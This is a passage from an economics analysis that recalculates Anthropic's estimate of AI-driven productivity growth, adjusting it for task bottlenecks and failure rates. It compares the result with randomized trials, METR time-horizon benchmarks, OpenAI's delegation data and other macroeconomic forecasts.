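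Anthropic recalculated its estimate for a range of values of σ. At σ = 0.5, the estimate falls from 1.8 points a year to between 0.7 and 0.9, before any deduction for failed attempts. At σ = 1.5, it rises to between 2.2 and 2.6. At σ = 0.5, bottlenecks lower the original estimate by more than failed attempts do.

### The formula

Within each occupation, Anthropic combines the speedups using a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which it describes in the ninth note to its chapter:

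job's productivity gain = (Σ time share × speedup^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Anthropic assigns a speedup of 1 to any task without a measured speedup. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so Anthropic uses its original sum of logarithms, which is the formula's limit as σ approaches 1.

Suppose AI speeds up half of a job's working time fivefold and does nothing for the other half:

- σ = 1: 5^0.5 = 2.24 times the original productivity
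- σ = 0.5: 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 5 + 0.5) = 1.67 times
- σ = 1.5: (0.5 × 5^(1/3) + 0.5)^3 = 2.49 times

At σ = 0.5, even an AI that did its half of the job instantly would only double productivity. Extending the fivefold speedup to three-quarters of the job would multiply productivity by 2.5.

After this step, Anthropic adds up the results across occupations as before, using Hulten's theorem. The correction therefore covers bottlenecks within jobs but not between them. If a clinic needs a nurse for every doctor, faster paperwork for doctors alone may not let it treat more patients, and the estimate does not account for that.

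The correction also makes it matter more which tasks Anthropic leaves out. At σ = 1, a task left out because it is too rare in the data adds nothing to the total. Below 1, leaving it out also lowers the estimated benefit of speeding up the other tasks. Suppose AI sped up another fifth of the example job fivefold, but those tasks were too rare in the data to be included. Including them would raise the log gain by 40% at σ = 1 and by 61% at σ = 0.5.

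### Why failures then matter less

With both corrections, at σ = 0.5, Anthropic gets 0.8 points for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API. It says the API results are more sensitive to σ, so the unadjusted 0.7 must be the API figure and 0.9 the Claude.ai figure. The deduction for failures therefore removes about 11% of the Claude.ai estimate and 14% of the API estimate, compared with 33% and 44% at σ = 1. These percentages are imprecise because of rounding, but the true cuts are at most 21% and 27%.

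A teacher might need an hour of planning for every hour of teaching. At σ = 0.5, Anthropic's formula gives the same answer as adding up the minutes. If AI makes planning 12 times faster but doesn't speed up teaching, planning takes 5 minutes and the whole cycle takes 65 minutes instead of 120. Multiplying the log gain for planning by a 67% success rate reduces its speedup to 5.3x, so planning takes about 11 minutes and the cycle 71. The log gain for the whole job falls by only 15% because the teacher still saves most of the planning time.

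The effect is small partly because Anthropic's rule for failures lets extra successful cases make up for failed ones as easily as at σ = 1, even when the rest of the calculation uses σ = 0.5. If the teacher had to write the failed third of the plans by hand, planning would take an average of 23 minutes and the cycle 83 minutes, and the log gain would fall by 40%. On this assumption, failures would still remove a large share of the gain after the correction for bottlenecks, and the combined estimates would be lower than 0.8 and 0.6.

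Bottlenecks also reduce the benefit of very large speedups. In the half-and-half job at σ = 1, going from a 12-fold to a 20-fold speedup raises the productivity gain from 3.5 to 4.5 times. At σ = 0.5, the same change raises it only from 1.85 to 1.90 times. Anthropic attributes the API's greater sensitivity to its narrower range of tasks, but the API's larger speedups probably contribute too.

### If workers can move their time

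Anthropic says its estimates are higher above σ = 1 because workers can shift toward the tasks where AI helps most. The formula in its note does not include this shift, because it keeps the hours on each task fixed and changes only how much the worker produces in them. That assumption may suit a teacher with a fixed timetable, but an accountant who finishes a report early can spend the afternoon checking figures.

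It is possible to work out what the formula would be if time could move. Let a be a task's share of working time before AI, t its share afterward, and s its speedup. The worker produces s × t of the task, and the job's output is

Y = (Σ a^(1/σ) × (s × t)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weights a^(1/σ) make the original division of time the best one before AI arrives. If the worker keeps to it, t = a and the expression reduces to Anthropic's formula. A worker who can choose will instead move time between tasks until another minute adds the same amount of output in each. This happens when t is proportional to a × s^(σ−1). Substituting that back gives

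Y = (Σ a × s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

The exponent is now σ − 1 instead of (σ − 1)/σ. This change is derived from the formula in the note and is not a published correction to the estimate, but the exponent is standard. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, also get σ − 1 when they use the same kind of production function for tasks within an occupation and let employers divide workers' time optimally.

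For the half-and-half job at σ = 0.5, productivity rises 1.91 times instead of 1.67. In a 40-hour week, the worker cuts the faster task from 20 hours to about 12 and spends the other 28 on the slower one. Output of the faster task triples, and output of the slower one rises by 38% even though AI does not help with it.

| σ | Gain if time stays fixed | Gain if time moves freely |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00x | 1.67x |
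| 0.3 | 1.33x | 1.80x |
| 0.5 | 1.67x | 1.91x |
| 1 | 2.24x | 2.24x |
| 1.5 | 2.49x | 2.62x |

For any mix of tasks and speedups, the gain with fixed time at σ = 0.5 equals the gain with free time at σ = 0, because the exponent is −1 in both cases. Anthropic would therefore get the same published range of 0.7 to 0.9 points if every job needed its tasks in fixed proportions but workers could move their time freely between them. If workers can do that, bottlenecks within jobs cannot lower the unadjusted estimate below this range.

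At σ = 0.5, the estimate would be higher if workers could move time freely between tasks, but the published totals don't show exactly how much higher. In the half-and-half job, moving time raises the log gain by 27% with a fivefold speedup and by 43% with a 12-fold one. Similar increases across the economy would raise the estimate of 0.7–0.9 percentage points to roughly 0.9–1.3, before deducting failures.

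All this assumes that Anthropic calculated its results with the formula in the note. The size of the drop suggests that it did. If workers could move their time freely between tasks, the API estimate could fall from 1.8 to 0.7 only if typical speedups were above 50x, but the API average is about 20x.

#### Whether time does move

Economic models differ on whether workers can shift time between tasks. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) fixes the time spent on each task and notes that relaxing this assumption could change the level of output. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the whole economy, assumes by default that labor moves freely between tasks, which it treats as one of two extreme cases.

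The best evidence that workers do shift their effort is indirect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) matched the AI applications that companies developed between 2010 and 2023 to their employees' tasks. It compared jobs by their tasks' average exposure to AI and by how concentrated that exposure was in a few tasks. A one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of a company's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while a one-standard-deviation rise in concentration increased it by about 7.5%.

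The second result is what one would expect if workers who no longer have to write expense reports spend that time on more useful work. But Hampole and colleagues measured employment, not hours per task, and their data largely exclude generative AI.

Generative AI may not have had this effect yet. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, finds that early adoption had no detectable effect on whether workers say technology has removed or created tasks in their jobs. Workers could still have moved hours between existing tasks without reporting that any were removed or created. Assuming fixed time seems reasonable for the first year or two after adoption, but is harder to defend in an estimate that covers a decade.

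### How easily tasks replace one another

Anthropic cites no evidence for σ = 0.5 and does not say which value of σ it thinks is most likely. The unadjusted estimate is about two and a half to four times as high at σ = 1.5 as at σ = 0.5.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume a much lower value, 0.3, in a model of US growth. They rely partly on studies of how easily companies replace labor with capital. One review of these studies reports an average elasticity of 0.3, and two recent studies find values of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are an upper bound on σ because companies can also respond to higher wages by giving more tasks to machines, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

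They also point out that the share of US private business income going to information technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If people could easily replace other inputs with computing, that share should have risen as computing got cheaper. The decline is consistent with an elasticity of substitution below 1.

This is good evidence that σ is below 1 across a whole industry, but Anthropic needs the value within a single job. Jones and Tonetti describe tasks such as tilling soil and planting seed, where no amount of one makes up for the absence of the other. A consultant may be better able to substitute one task for another, such as by sending a client a detailed written analysis instead of holding a third meeting. So no single value of σ will probably be right for every job, or perhaps even for every pair of tasks within a job.

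Their value also can't be used directly in Anthropic's formula, because their model lets companies move labor between tasks. At σ = 0.3, the half-and-half job becomes 1.80 times as productive if time can move freely between tasks, but only 1.33 times as productive under Anthropic's formula. Using 0.3 in that formula without changing the exponent would therefore greatly overstate the bottleneck.

A better estimate would require data on how workers' hours and output changed, task by task, after they started using AI. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans proposes collecting part of this data by recording the time spent on each task before and after adoption, along with the quality of the tasks that remain.

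Some bottlenecks don't fit the CES formula. According to *Workflows and Automation*, workers may keep doing a task that a machine could do because the practice makes them better at related tasks. A lawyer might still read contracts in full to prepare for the negotiation. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks then adds little output, and automating the rest adds more. But in Anthropic's formula at σ = 0.5, a speedup on the first few tasks always adds something.

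### Where the unaided time lies

Anthropic's measure of how much of a working day Claude could handle, which it calls effective AI coverage, gives some idea of which jobs have the largest bottlenecks. The formula is

effective coverage = Σ (share of the day spent on the task × success rate)

The share of the day combines Claude's estimate of the hours a task takes with survey data on how often workers do it. Tasks that don't appear in the Claude.ai data count as zero.

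By the January report, Anthropic had seen AI used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, up from 36% in earlier work. These counts don't measure how much AI affects each job. Even a job with 90% of its tasks covered may not change much, because Claude may fail at important tasks or not cover the ones that take the most time.

Data entry clerks have one of the highest effective coverage scores, although Claude covers only two of their nine tasks. One of the two, reading and entering data from source documents, takes the most time and has a high success rate. Radiologists also score higher than their task count would suggest, and the tasks Claude does not cover are hands-on and administrative.

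Microbiologists are the opposite case. Claude covers half of their tasks but not the most time-consuming one, hands-on research with specialized laboratory equipment, so faster literature summaries would leave most of their week unchanged.

Suppose, using invented shares, that AI makes 80% of a clerk's workday and 20% of a microbiologist's five times faster. At σ = 1, the clerk's productivity rises 3.6 times and the microbiologist's 1.4 times. In Anthropic's formula at σ = 0.5, the gains are 2.8 and 1.2 times. The bottleneck removes about a fifth of the clerk's log gain and nearly half of the microbiologist's, so the correction reduces gains proportionally more in jobs where AI helps least.

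The coverage scores may be too high for some occupations. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) warn that measures based on chat logs tend to assign too many chats to generic activities that span many occupations. If someone planning a holiday asks Claude to compare prices, Anthropic might match the conversation to a purchasing manager's task. Bick, Blandin and colleagues also find that, within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI. Much of the work now done without AI is therefore done by people who haven't adopted it, and the growth estimate assumes they will all do so within ten years.

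### What bottlenecks may do to pay

A bottleneck that limits productivity can also make the worker who handles it more valuable. Anthropic cites this argument from *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026). *O-Ring Automation* models jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one badly done task spoils the rest. Each worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can give the others more attention.

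Suppose a lawyer divides 40 hours equally between reviewing documents and advising clients, and the quality of each task is proportional to the hours spent on it. Multiplying the two qualities gives the value of the work, 20 × 20 = 400. If AI takes over the review at the same quality, the lawyer can spend all 40 hours on advice, and the value rises to 20 × 40 = 800. If the AI's reviews are only half as good, the value is still 10 × 40 = 400.

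The lawyer's time has become more productive, so pay can rise. Gans and Goldfarb find that this can happen as long as automation is only partial. But the result depends on the worker moving time to the bottleneck, which Anthropic's formula does not allow. If the hours spent on each task were fixed, the lawyer would review more documents but give no better advice.

Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that when a job's tasks depend on one another, measures that add up the automatable parts will overstate how many workers AI displaces. Effective AI coverage is one of these measures. A score of 60% would mean that Claude could do 60% of the day's work, not that an employer would need 60% fewer people.

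Whether workers gain depends partly on demand. Gans notes that lawyers whose jobs are mostly automated might have less work, so firms would need fewer of them. But if cheaper or better advice attracts enough new clients, the firms may keep them all. The effect on pay also becomes harder to predict once full automation is realistic, because the employer then has an alternative to the worker.

The number of tasks in a job also matters. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs* that companies have a stronger incentive to automate jobs with few tasks, because adopting AI is costly and pays off more when it replaces the whole job. By that reasoning, data entry clerks are more at risk of automation than radiologists, even though both have high effective coverage.

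Pay can fall even when AI only helps people work faster. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) show in *Tasks At Work* that making workers more productive at some of their tasks can reduce their real wages, especially if demand for those tasks hardly grows as they become cheaper. For example, if companies need a fixed number of reports, faster report writers compete for the same amount of work.

Earlier automation provides some evidence of higher pay. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) studied job advertisements and found that employers raised pay offers by 8.7% after automating, in both routine and non-routine jobs. The employers also asked for more detailed skills, so part of the increase may reflect a search for better-qualified people rather than a raise for existing staff.

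## What experiments and benchmarks show about speed and reliability

Anthropic's corrections for failures and bottlenecks both start from Claude's own estimates of the time people save and its judgments of whether it succeeded. Randomized trials can check the time savings, because researchers time people working with and without AI. Benchmarks and companies' records of delegated work are better evidence of the success rates.

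### Trials from before 2025

In its November 2025 note, Anthropic listed trial results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, plus one negative result, all below its own estimate of 80%. It did not describe the studies, but the four positive figures match those in well-known papers, all of which tested AI tools from 2023 or earlier.

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, took 56% less time. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations. ChatGPT cut the time by 40%, and graders rated the work more highly.

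*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) used trials with 4,867 developers at three companies and estimated that access to Copilot led them to complete 26% more tasks. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 customer support agents, who resolved 14% more issues per hour with an AI assistant. The second study was not a randomized trial and relied on the company introducing the tool to different agents at different times. Both figures are increases in output over the same amount of time, equivalent to time savings of 21% and 12%.

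These results already include much of the time lost to failures, because the time measured in a trial includes fixing the AI's mistakes. They are therefore best compared with Anthropic's savings after the deduction for failures. At the overall success rates, Anthropic's rule reduces an 80% saving to about 66% for Claude.ai and 55% for the API. The saving in the web server trial was close to the API figure, and the saving in the writing trial was somewhat below it.

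The savings of 21% and 12% are much lower, but they come from people doing their ordinary jobs, including work the tool didn't help with. They are closer to the gain for a whole job than to the gain on one task.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

The negative result on Anthropic's list is presumably from METR's early 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long each task took. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

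The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed they had saved 20%. This is a reason to discount surveys such as Anthropic's, in which 86% of regular users said AI had made their work faster.

The trial is good evidence about a narrow group, developers who knew their projects so well that there was less for AI to contribute. The models they used were much weaker than today's. METR measured only time, so the trial can't show how often the AI succeeded.

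#### The late-2025 trial

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten developers from the original trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more developers decline. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how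 long each task had taken.

METR concludes that the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate. Anthropic's data overstate the speedup because people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, whereas developers kept many such tasks out of METR's trial. The true saving for software work is therefore probably between the trial's 4% to 18% and the roughly 80% that Anthropic estimates from conversations.

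That range is wide, but the lower half seems more likely. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial benefit. Suppose developers held back a third of their work, measured in hours without AI, and AI would have saved 80% of the time on it. With a 6% saving on the rest, the total saving would be 31%.

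The table shows the trial results on Anthropic's scale. An 80% time saving is a log gain of 1.61, or 1.08 after adjusting for failures at the Claude.ai success rate.

| Work studied | Change in time | Log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a web server | −56% | 0.82 |
| Professional writing | −40% | 0.51 |
| Software development at three companies | −21% | 0.23 |
| Customer support | −12% | 0.13 |
| Open-source development, early 2025 | +19% | −0.17 |
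| Open-source development, late 2025, returning developers | −18% | 0.20 |
| Open-source development, late 2025, new developers | −4% | 0.04 |

A trial from January 2026 also found little gain in speed. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant, and did worse on a quiz about what they had learned. Tamkin also co-authored Anthropic's November estimate. Because the trial involved learning new material, it is weaker evidence about routine work.

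In its list of limitations, Anthropic mentions a recent trial of end-to-end software features that found no time savings. It doesn't name the trial, but the description could also fit METR's.

#### What the estimate assumes about developers

Software developers account for 19% of the November estimate, or 3.4 of its 18 log points. They earn roughly 2.3% of US wages, so their average log gain in the calculation must be about 1.5. That would make a typical developer about 4.5 times as productive across the whole job, including meetings. If that log gain is multiplied by 61%, the success rate for software requests on Claude.ai, developers would still be 2.5 times as productive.

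Nothing in METR's trials supports a gain of that size from late-2025 models. The best case for one comes from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Using that figure and standard economic assumptions, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, it applies to some of the heaviest users of AI, working with models released after the estimate.

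Most of the trials cover programming, which limits how much they can lower the economy-wide figure. If AI saved developers 18% of their time and the rest of the estimate stayed the same, the unadjusted total would fall from 1.8 to 1.5 points. Occupations other than software development account for 81% of the estimated gain, and for those this report describes only old trials or none.

### Anthropic's measure applied to METR's own staff

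In February 2026, METR used Claude Code transcripts and Anthropic's definition of time saved to estimate time savings of 33% to 92% for seven of its technical staff. Its trial had found savings of 4% to 18% months earlier. The people and projects differed, but the size of the gap suggests that estimates from transcripts tend to be much higher than those from timed work.

Estimates of AI speedup can be too high partly because people use AI for things they would otherwise skip. METR had a staff member review eight proposed code changes, and 3.5 of them were work that this person would not have done without AI. That work made up about 47% of the estimated time the eight changes would have taken without AI. If it had no value, a fourfold speedup would shrink to about 2.1x. It presumably had some value, so the true speedup would be between 2.1x and 4x.

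Another reason is that the method compares each person with a generic experienced engineer, but staff mostly do work they specialize in and would finish it sooner than that engineer. GPT-5, which graded the transcripts, also tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. Claude's judgments of success may have the same weakness.

The author also separates the speedup on coding from the gain over a whole day. The author calculates that someone who spends four hours coding at a 4x speedup and four hours in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done that day. This calculation assumes that extra code fully substitutes for extra meetings. The gain would be 2x under Anthropic's original formula, and 1.6x if the work needed code and meetings in fixed proportions.

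The transcript study points to one way trials can understate the gain. METR's first trial had developers work on one issue at a time, while the staff member with the largest time saving ran several agents in parallel. A trial that rules out parallel work will miss part of the benefit for people who work that way, although METR notes that the extra tasks may be less valuable.

### How METR measures time horizons

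Unlike these studies, METR's time horizon benchmark measures how often AI completes tasks by itself. Anthropic compared its own success rates with this benchmark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time.

METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. METR then runs each AI agent six times on each task and scores most of the results automatically. Finally, it fits a curve of this form:

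chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^b)

The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length equals the time horizon, the chance is 50%.

In METR's tests, every model works alone on the same tasks, so a longer time horizon means a more capable model. A higher success rate in Anthropic's data doesn't necessarily mean that, because users choose the tasks and can help. However, METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that performance is substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

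The two organizations also measure task length differently. METR's professionals have little background on a task, like a new hire, while Anthropic asks Claude to imagine someone with all the relevant context. A job that takes METR's contractor two hours might take Anthropic's imagined professional one hour. Sonnet 4.5's two-hour horizon would therefore be shorter on Anthropic's scale, which makes it harder to reconcile with Anthropic's estimates of 3.5 hours for the API and 19 hours for Claude.ai.

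METR's results fit the API success rate better than the Claude.ai rate. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks of 1.7 hours, the API average, and Claude judged that it had succeeded in 49% of API records. Claude.ai tasks average 3.1 hours, yet Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of them. Users' help, their choice of tasks, or leniency in Claude's judgments could explain the difference. METR's data can't separate these explanations.

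#### Whether a second attempt helps

METR's repeated runs also provide evidence about the consequences of a failure. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This counts against the rule of retrying until the AI succeeds, which assumes every attempt has the same chance. If a third of tasks fail every time, repeating the same attempt will never finish them. People who rewrite their prompts should do better than METR's agents, which got no help between runs. Still, at least for longer tasks, the pattern makes the time needed to do failed tasks by hand more relevant than the time spent retrying.

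#### How quickly the horizon has grown

The January report gave time horizons of two hours for Sonnet 4.5 and about five hours for Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The interval around that estimate is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly everything in the test.

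METR had few long tasks for telling such models apart. In January 2026, it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR later marked any time horizon above 16 hours measured on those tasks as unreliable.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Kwa, West and colleagues had estimated a doubling time of seven months for the period since 2019. The earlier five-hour figure and the 27-hour figure come from different sets of tasks, so their ratio is not a good measure of the growth rate. It gives a 5.4-fold increase in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months would give a tenfold one.

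The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in task lengths could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

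Success at work also doesn't rise evenly with a model's time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The success that matters for Anthropic's estimate is on the tasks people are paid to do, many of which are short. Once a model reliably does two-hour tasks, raising its horizon from 20 hours to 40 adds little to its success on those tasks.

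### Success on real work

METR's November tests included work that is harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

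Epoch AI found something similar when it tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model that falls short of that standard can still save a lot of time, since an employee can finish a good draft. But the result suggests that the models of late 2025 did not remove the need for checking and repair.

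OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives the most direct figures on delegated work, estimating how often agents completed research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave them. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help, up from 23% in March. The rate depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

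The 46% result on tasks of two to four hours is lower than a time horizon of 27 hours would suggest, but the two measures differ. Research at OpenAI depends on context that an agent may lack, and its goals are often less clear than those of a benchmark task. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths at 80% success and finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation adds uncertainty, but measurement error in METR's task lengths is far too small to explain the gap.

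OpenAI's rates have the same selection problem as Anthropic's, because researchers choose what to delegate. But they are stricter in that they count only work that agents finished unaided. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours in OpenAI's earlier figures, from September, had needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic would count a task completed with such help on Claude.ai as a success.

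Cost is another reason not to apply OpenAI's rates to the whole economy. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Few employers would pay that much, and Anthropic's estimate doesn't subtract the cost of AI.

These figures support Anthropic's decision to deduct for failures. Much stronger models than Sonnet 4.5 still fail at a large share of real tasks lasting a few hours. But the success rate at OpenAI doubled in seven months, so it is hard to defend assuming that late-2025 failure rates will last a decade. OpenAI cautions in its September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as its measures of agent use, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

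### How much better reliability could add

Under Anthropic's formula, fewer failures can raise the estimate to at most 1.8 points a year. It would return to that level if Claude succeeded at every task, a gain of 0.6 points for the Claude.ai estimate and 0.8 for the API estimate. Each increase of ten percentage points in the average success rate adds 0.18 points.

OpenAI's progress suggests how quickly success rates could rise. Between March and October, the odds of success on its two-to-four-hour tasks nearly tripled, from about 0.30 (23 successes for every 77 failures) to 0.85. If the odds behind Anthropic's totals improved by the same factor, the average success rate would rise from 67% to 85% on Claude.ai and from 56% to 78% on the API. The estimate would then be about 1.5 points for Claude.ai, more than half of the way back to 1.8, and about 1.4 points for the API, half of the way back.

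For the estimate to exceed 1.8, AI would have to help with more tasks or save more time on each one. The table starts from the earlier simplification that the whole estimate comes from fivefold speedups on tasks that account for about 11% of wages. It then changes either the share of wages or the speedup.

| Average success rate | 11% of wages, 5x speedup | 15% of wages, 5x speedup | 11% of wages, 10x speedup |
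|---|---|---|---|
| 56% (API estimate) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 67% (Claude.ai estimate) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Larger time savings could also make up for failures. At a 67% success rate, the estimate would return to 1.8 if the average time saving rose from 80% to 91%, an 11x speedup. At a 56% success rate, the average saving would have to reach about 94%, an 18x speedup.

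The ceiling of 1.8 applies only if the success rate changes and the other inputs stay the same. In practice, reliability would probably affect those inputs too. People who trust an AI with a task will use it for that task more often, which could bring rare tasks above the cut-off Anthropic uses to decide which tasks count. They may also spend less time checking the output.

Bottlenecks considerably lower the maximum estimate. With σ at 0.5, perfect success would raise the Claude.ai estimate only from 0.8 to 0.9 and the API estimate from 0.6 to 0.7. Under that assumption, using AI to speed up more tasks would matter far more than making it reliable at the tasks it already speeds up.

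Errors in the estimated time savings could easily outweigh any gain from reliability. If AI saved 56% of the time on the tasks in the estimate, as it did in the web server trial, instead of 80%, the total would be 0.9 percentage points a year. With the 40% saving from the writing trial, it would be 0.6. Neither figure needs a deduction for time lost to failures, because the trials already counted it. Both trials used models that are now several years old, so current savings on the same tasks are probably larger. METR has had difficulty finding developers willing to work without AI, so a trial to measure current savings will be harder to run.

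## What the revision implies for growth forecasts

Small differences in annual growth add up over ten years. The table shows how much higher output per hour would be after a decade under each estimate.

| Estimate | Points a year | Gain after ten years | Equivalent in ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 1.8 | 20% | 10 years |
| Adjusted for success, Claude.ai | 1.2 | 13% | 6.7 years |
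| Adjusted for success, API | 1.0 | 10% | 5.6 years |
| Both corrections, Claude.ai | 0.8 | 8% | 4.5 years |
| Both corrections, API | 0.6 | 6% | 3.4 years |

The last column shows how long the economy would take to make the same gain at 1.8% a year, Anthropic's baseline growth rate. US output is now over $30 trillion a year. If people work the same hours, lowering the estimate from 1.8 to 1.0 percentage points reduces projected annual output at the end of the decade by almost $3 trillion, measured against today's economy.

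Because the gain happens only once, a gain of 10% averages out to about a third of a point a year over 30 years.

### The comparison with the late 1990s

Appel and colleagues write that adding 1.0 percentage point to annual US productivity growth would return it to its rate in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Labor productivity grew by roughly 3% a year then. Adding 1.0 point to the baseline of 1.8% gives 2.8%, which is close enough to support the claim.

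The baseline has since changed. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, labor productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. The choice of baseline matters almost as much as the AI estimate, because adding one percentage point to 2.3% would put growth above the late-1990s rate, while adding it to 1.5% would leave growth well below that rate.

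The claim does not hold for TFP. Adding the API estimate's 0.6 points of TFP growth to the recent average of 0.7% gives 1.3%, and the Claude.ai estimate gives 1.4%. Both are below the 1.6% rate from 1995 to 2004. To reach 1.6%, AI would have to add 1.5 points a year to labor productivity. The original estimate was high enough, but neither revised estimate is.

In November, Anthropic had also said AI could bring back the growth of the late 1990s, but it was discussing TFP and an estimate of 1.8. In January, it made the same comparison for labor productivity with an estimate of 1.0. Each statement is roughly right for its own measure, but a reader who sees both could easily conclude that the revision didn't affect the comparison.

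The two measures differ partly because labor productivity has recently grown faster than TFP growth would account for. By Anthropic's conversion, TFP growth of 0.7% corresponds to labor productivity growth of about 1.2%, not 1.8%. The rest presumably came from sources such as investment or a better-qualified workforce, and may not continue.

### How other estimates compare

Economists estimate AI's effect on TFP, labor productivity or GDP, and over different periods, so the figures below are all given in percentage points of annual labor productivity growth. The conversions use a labor share of 0.6 and assume that total hours worked don't change, so a percentage gain in GDP is an equal gain in labor productivity.

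*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Daron Acemoglu, 2024) gives the lowest well-known estimate, a TFP gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.1 points of labor productivity a year. Acemoglu assumed that companies would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's work and save 27% of the labor cost on it. The 27% is the average saving in two of the early studies described above, on professional writing and customer support.

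Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), writing for the OECD, estimated 0.4 to 0.9 points a year. They used gains per task similar to those in the early trials and assumed AI would reach more of the economy, though adoption would still be only partial after ten years. Their 2025 update estimated 0.4 to 1.3 points for the countries most exposed to AI, including the US.

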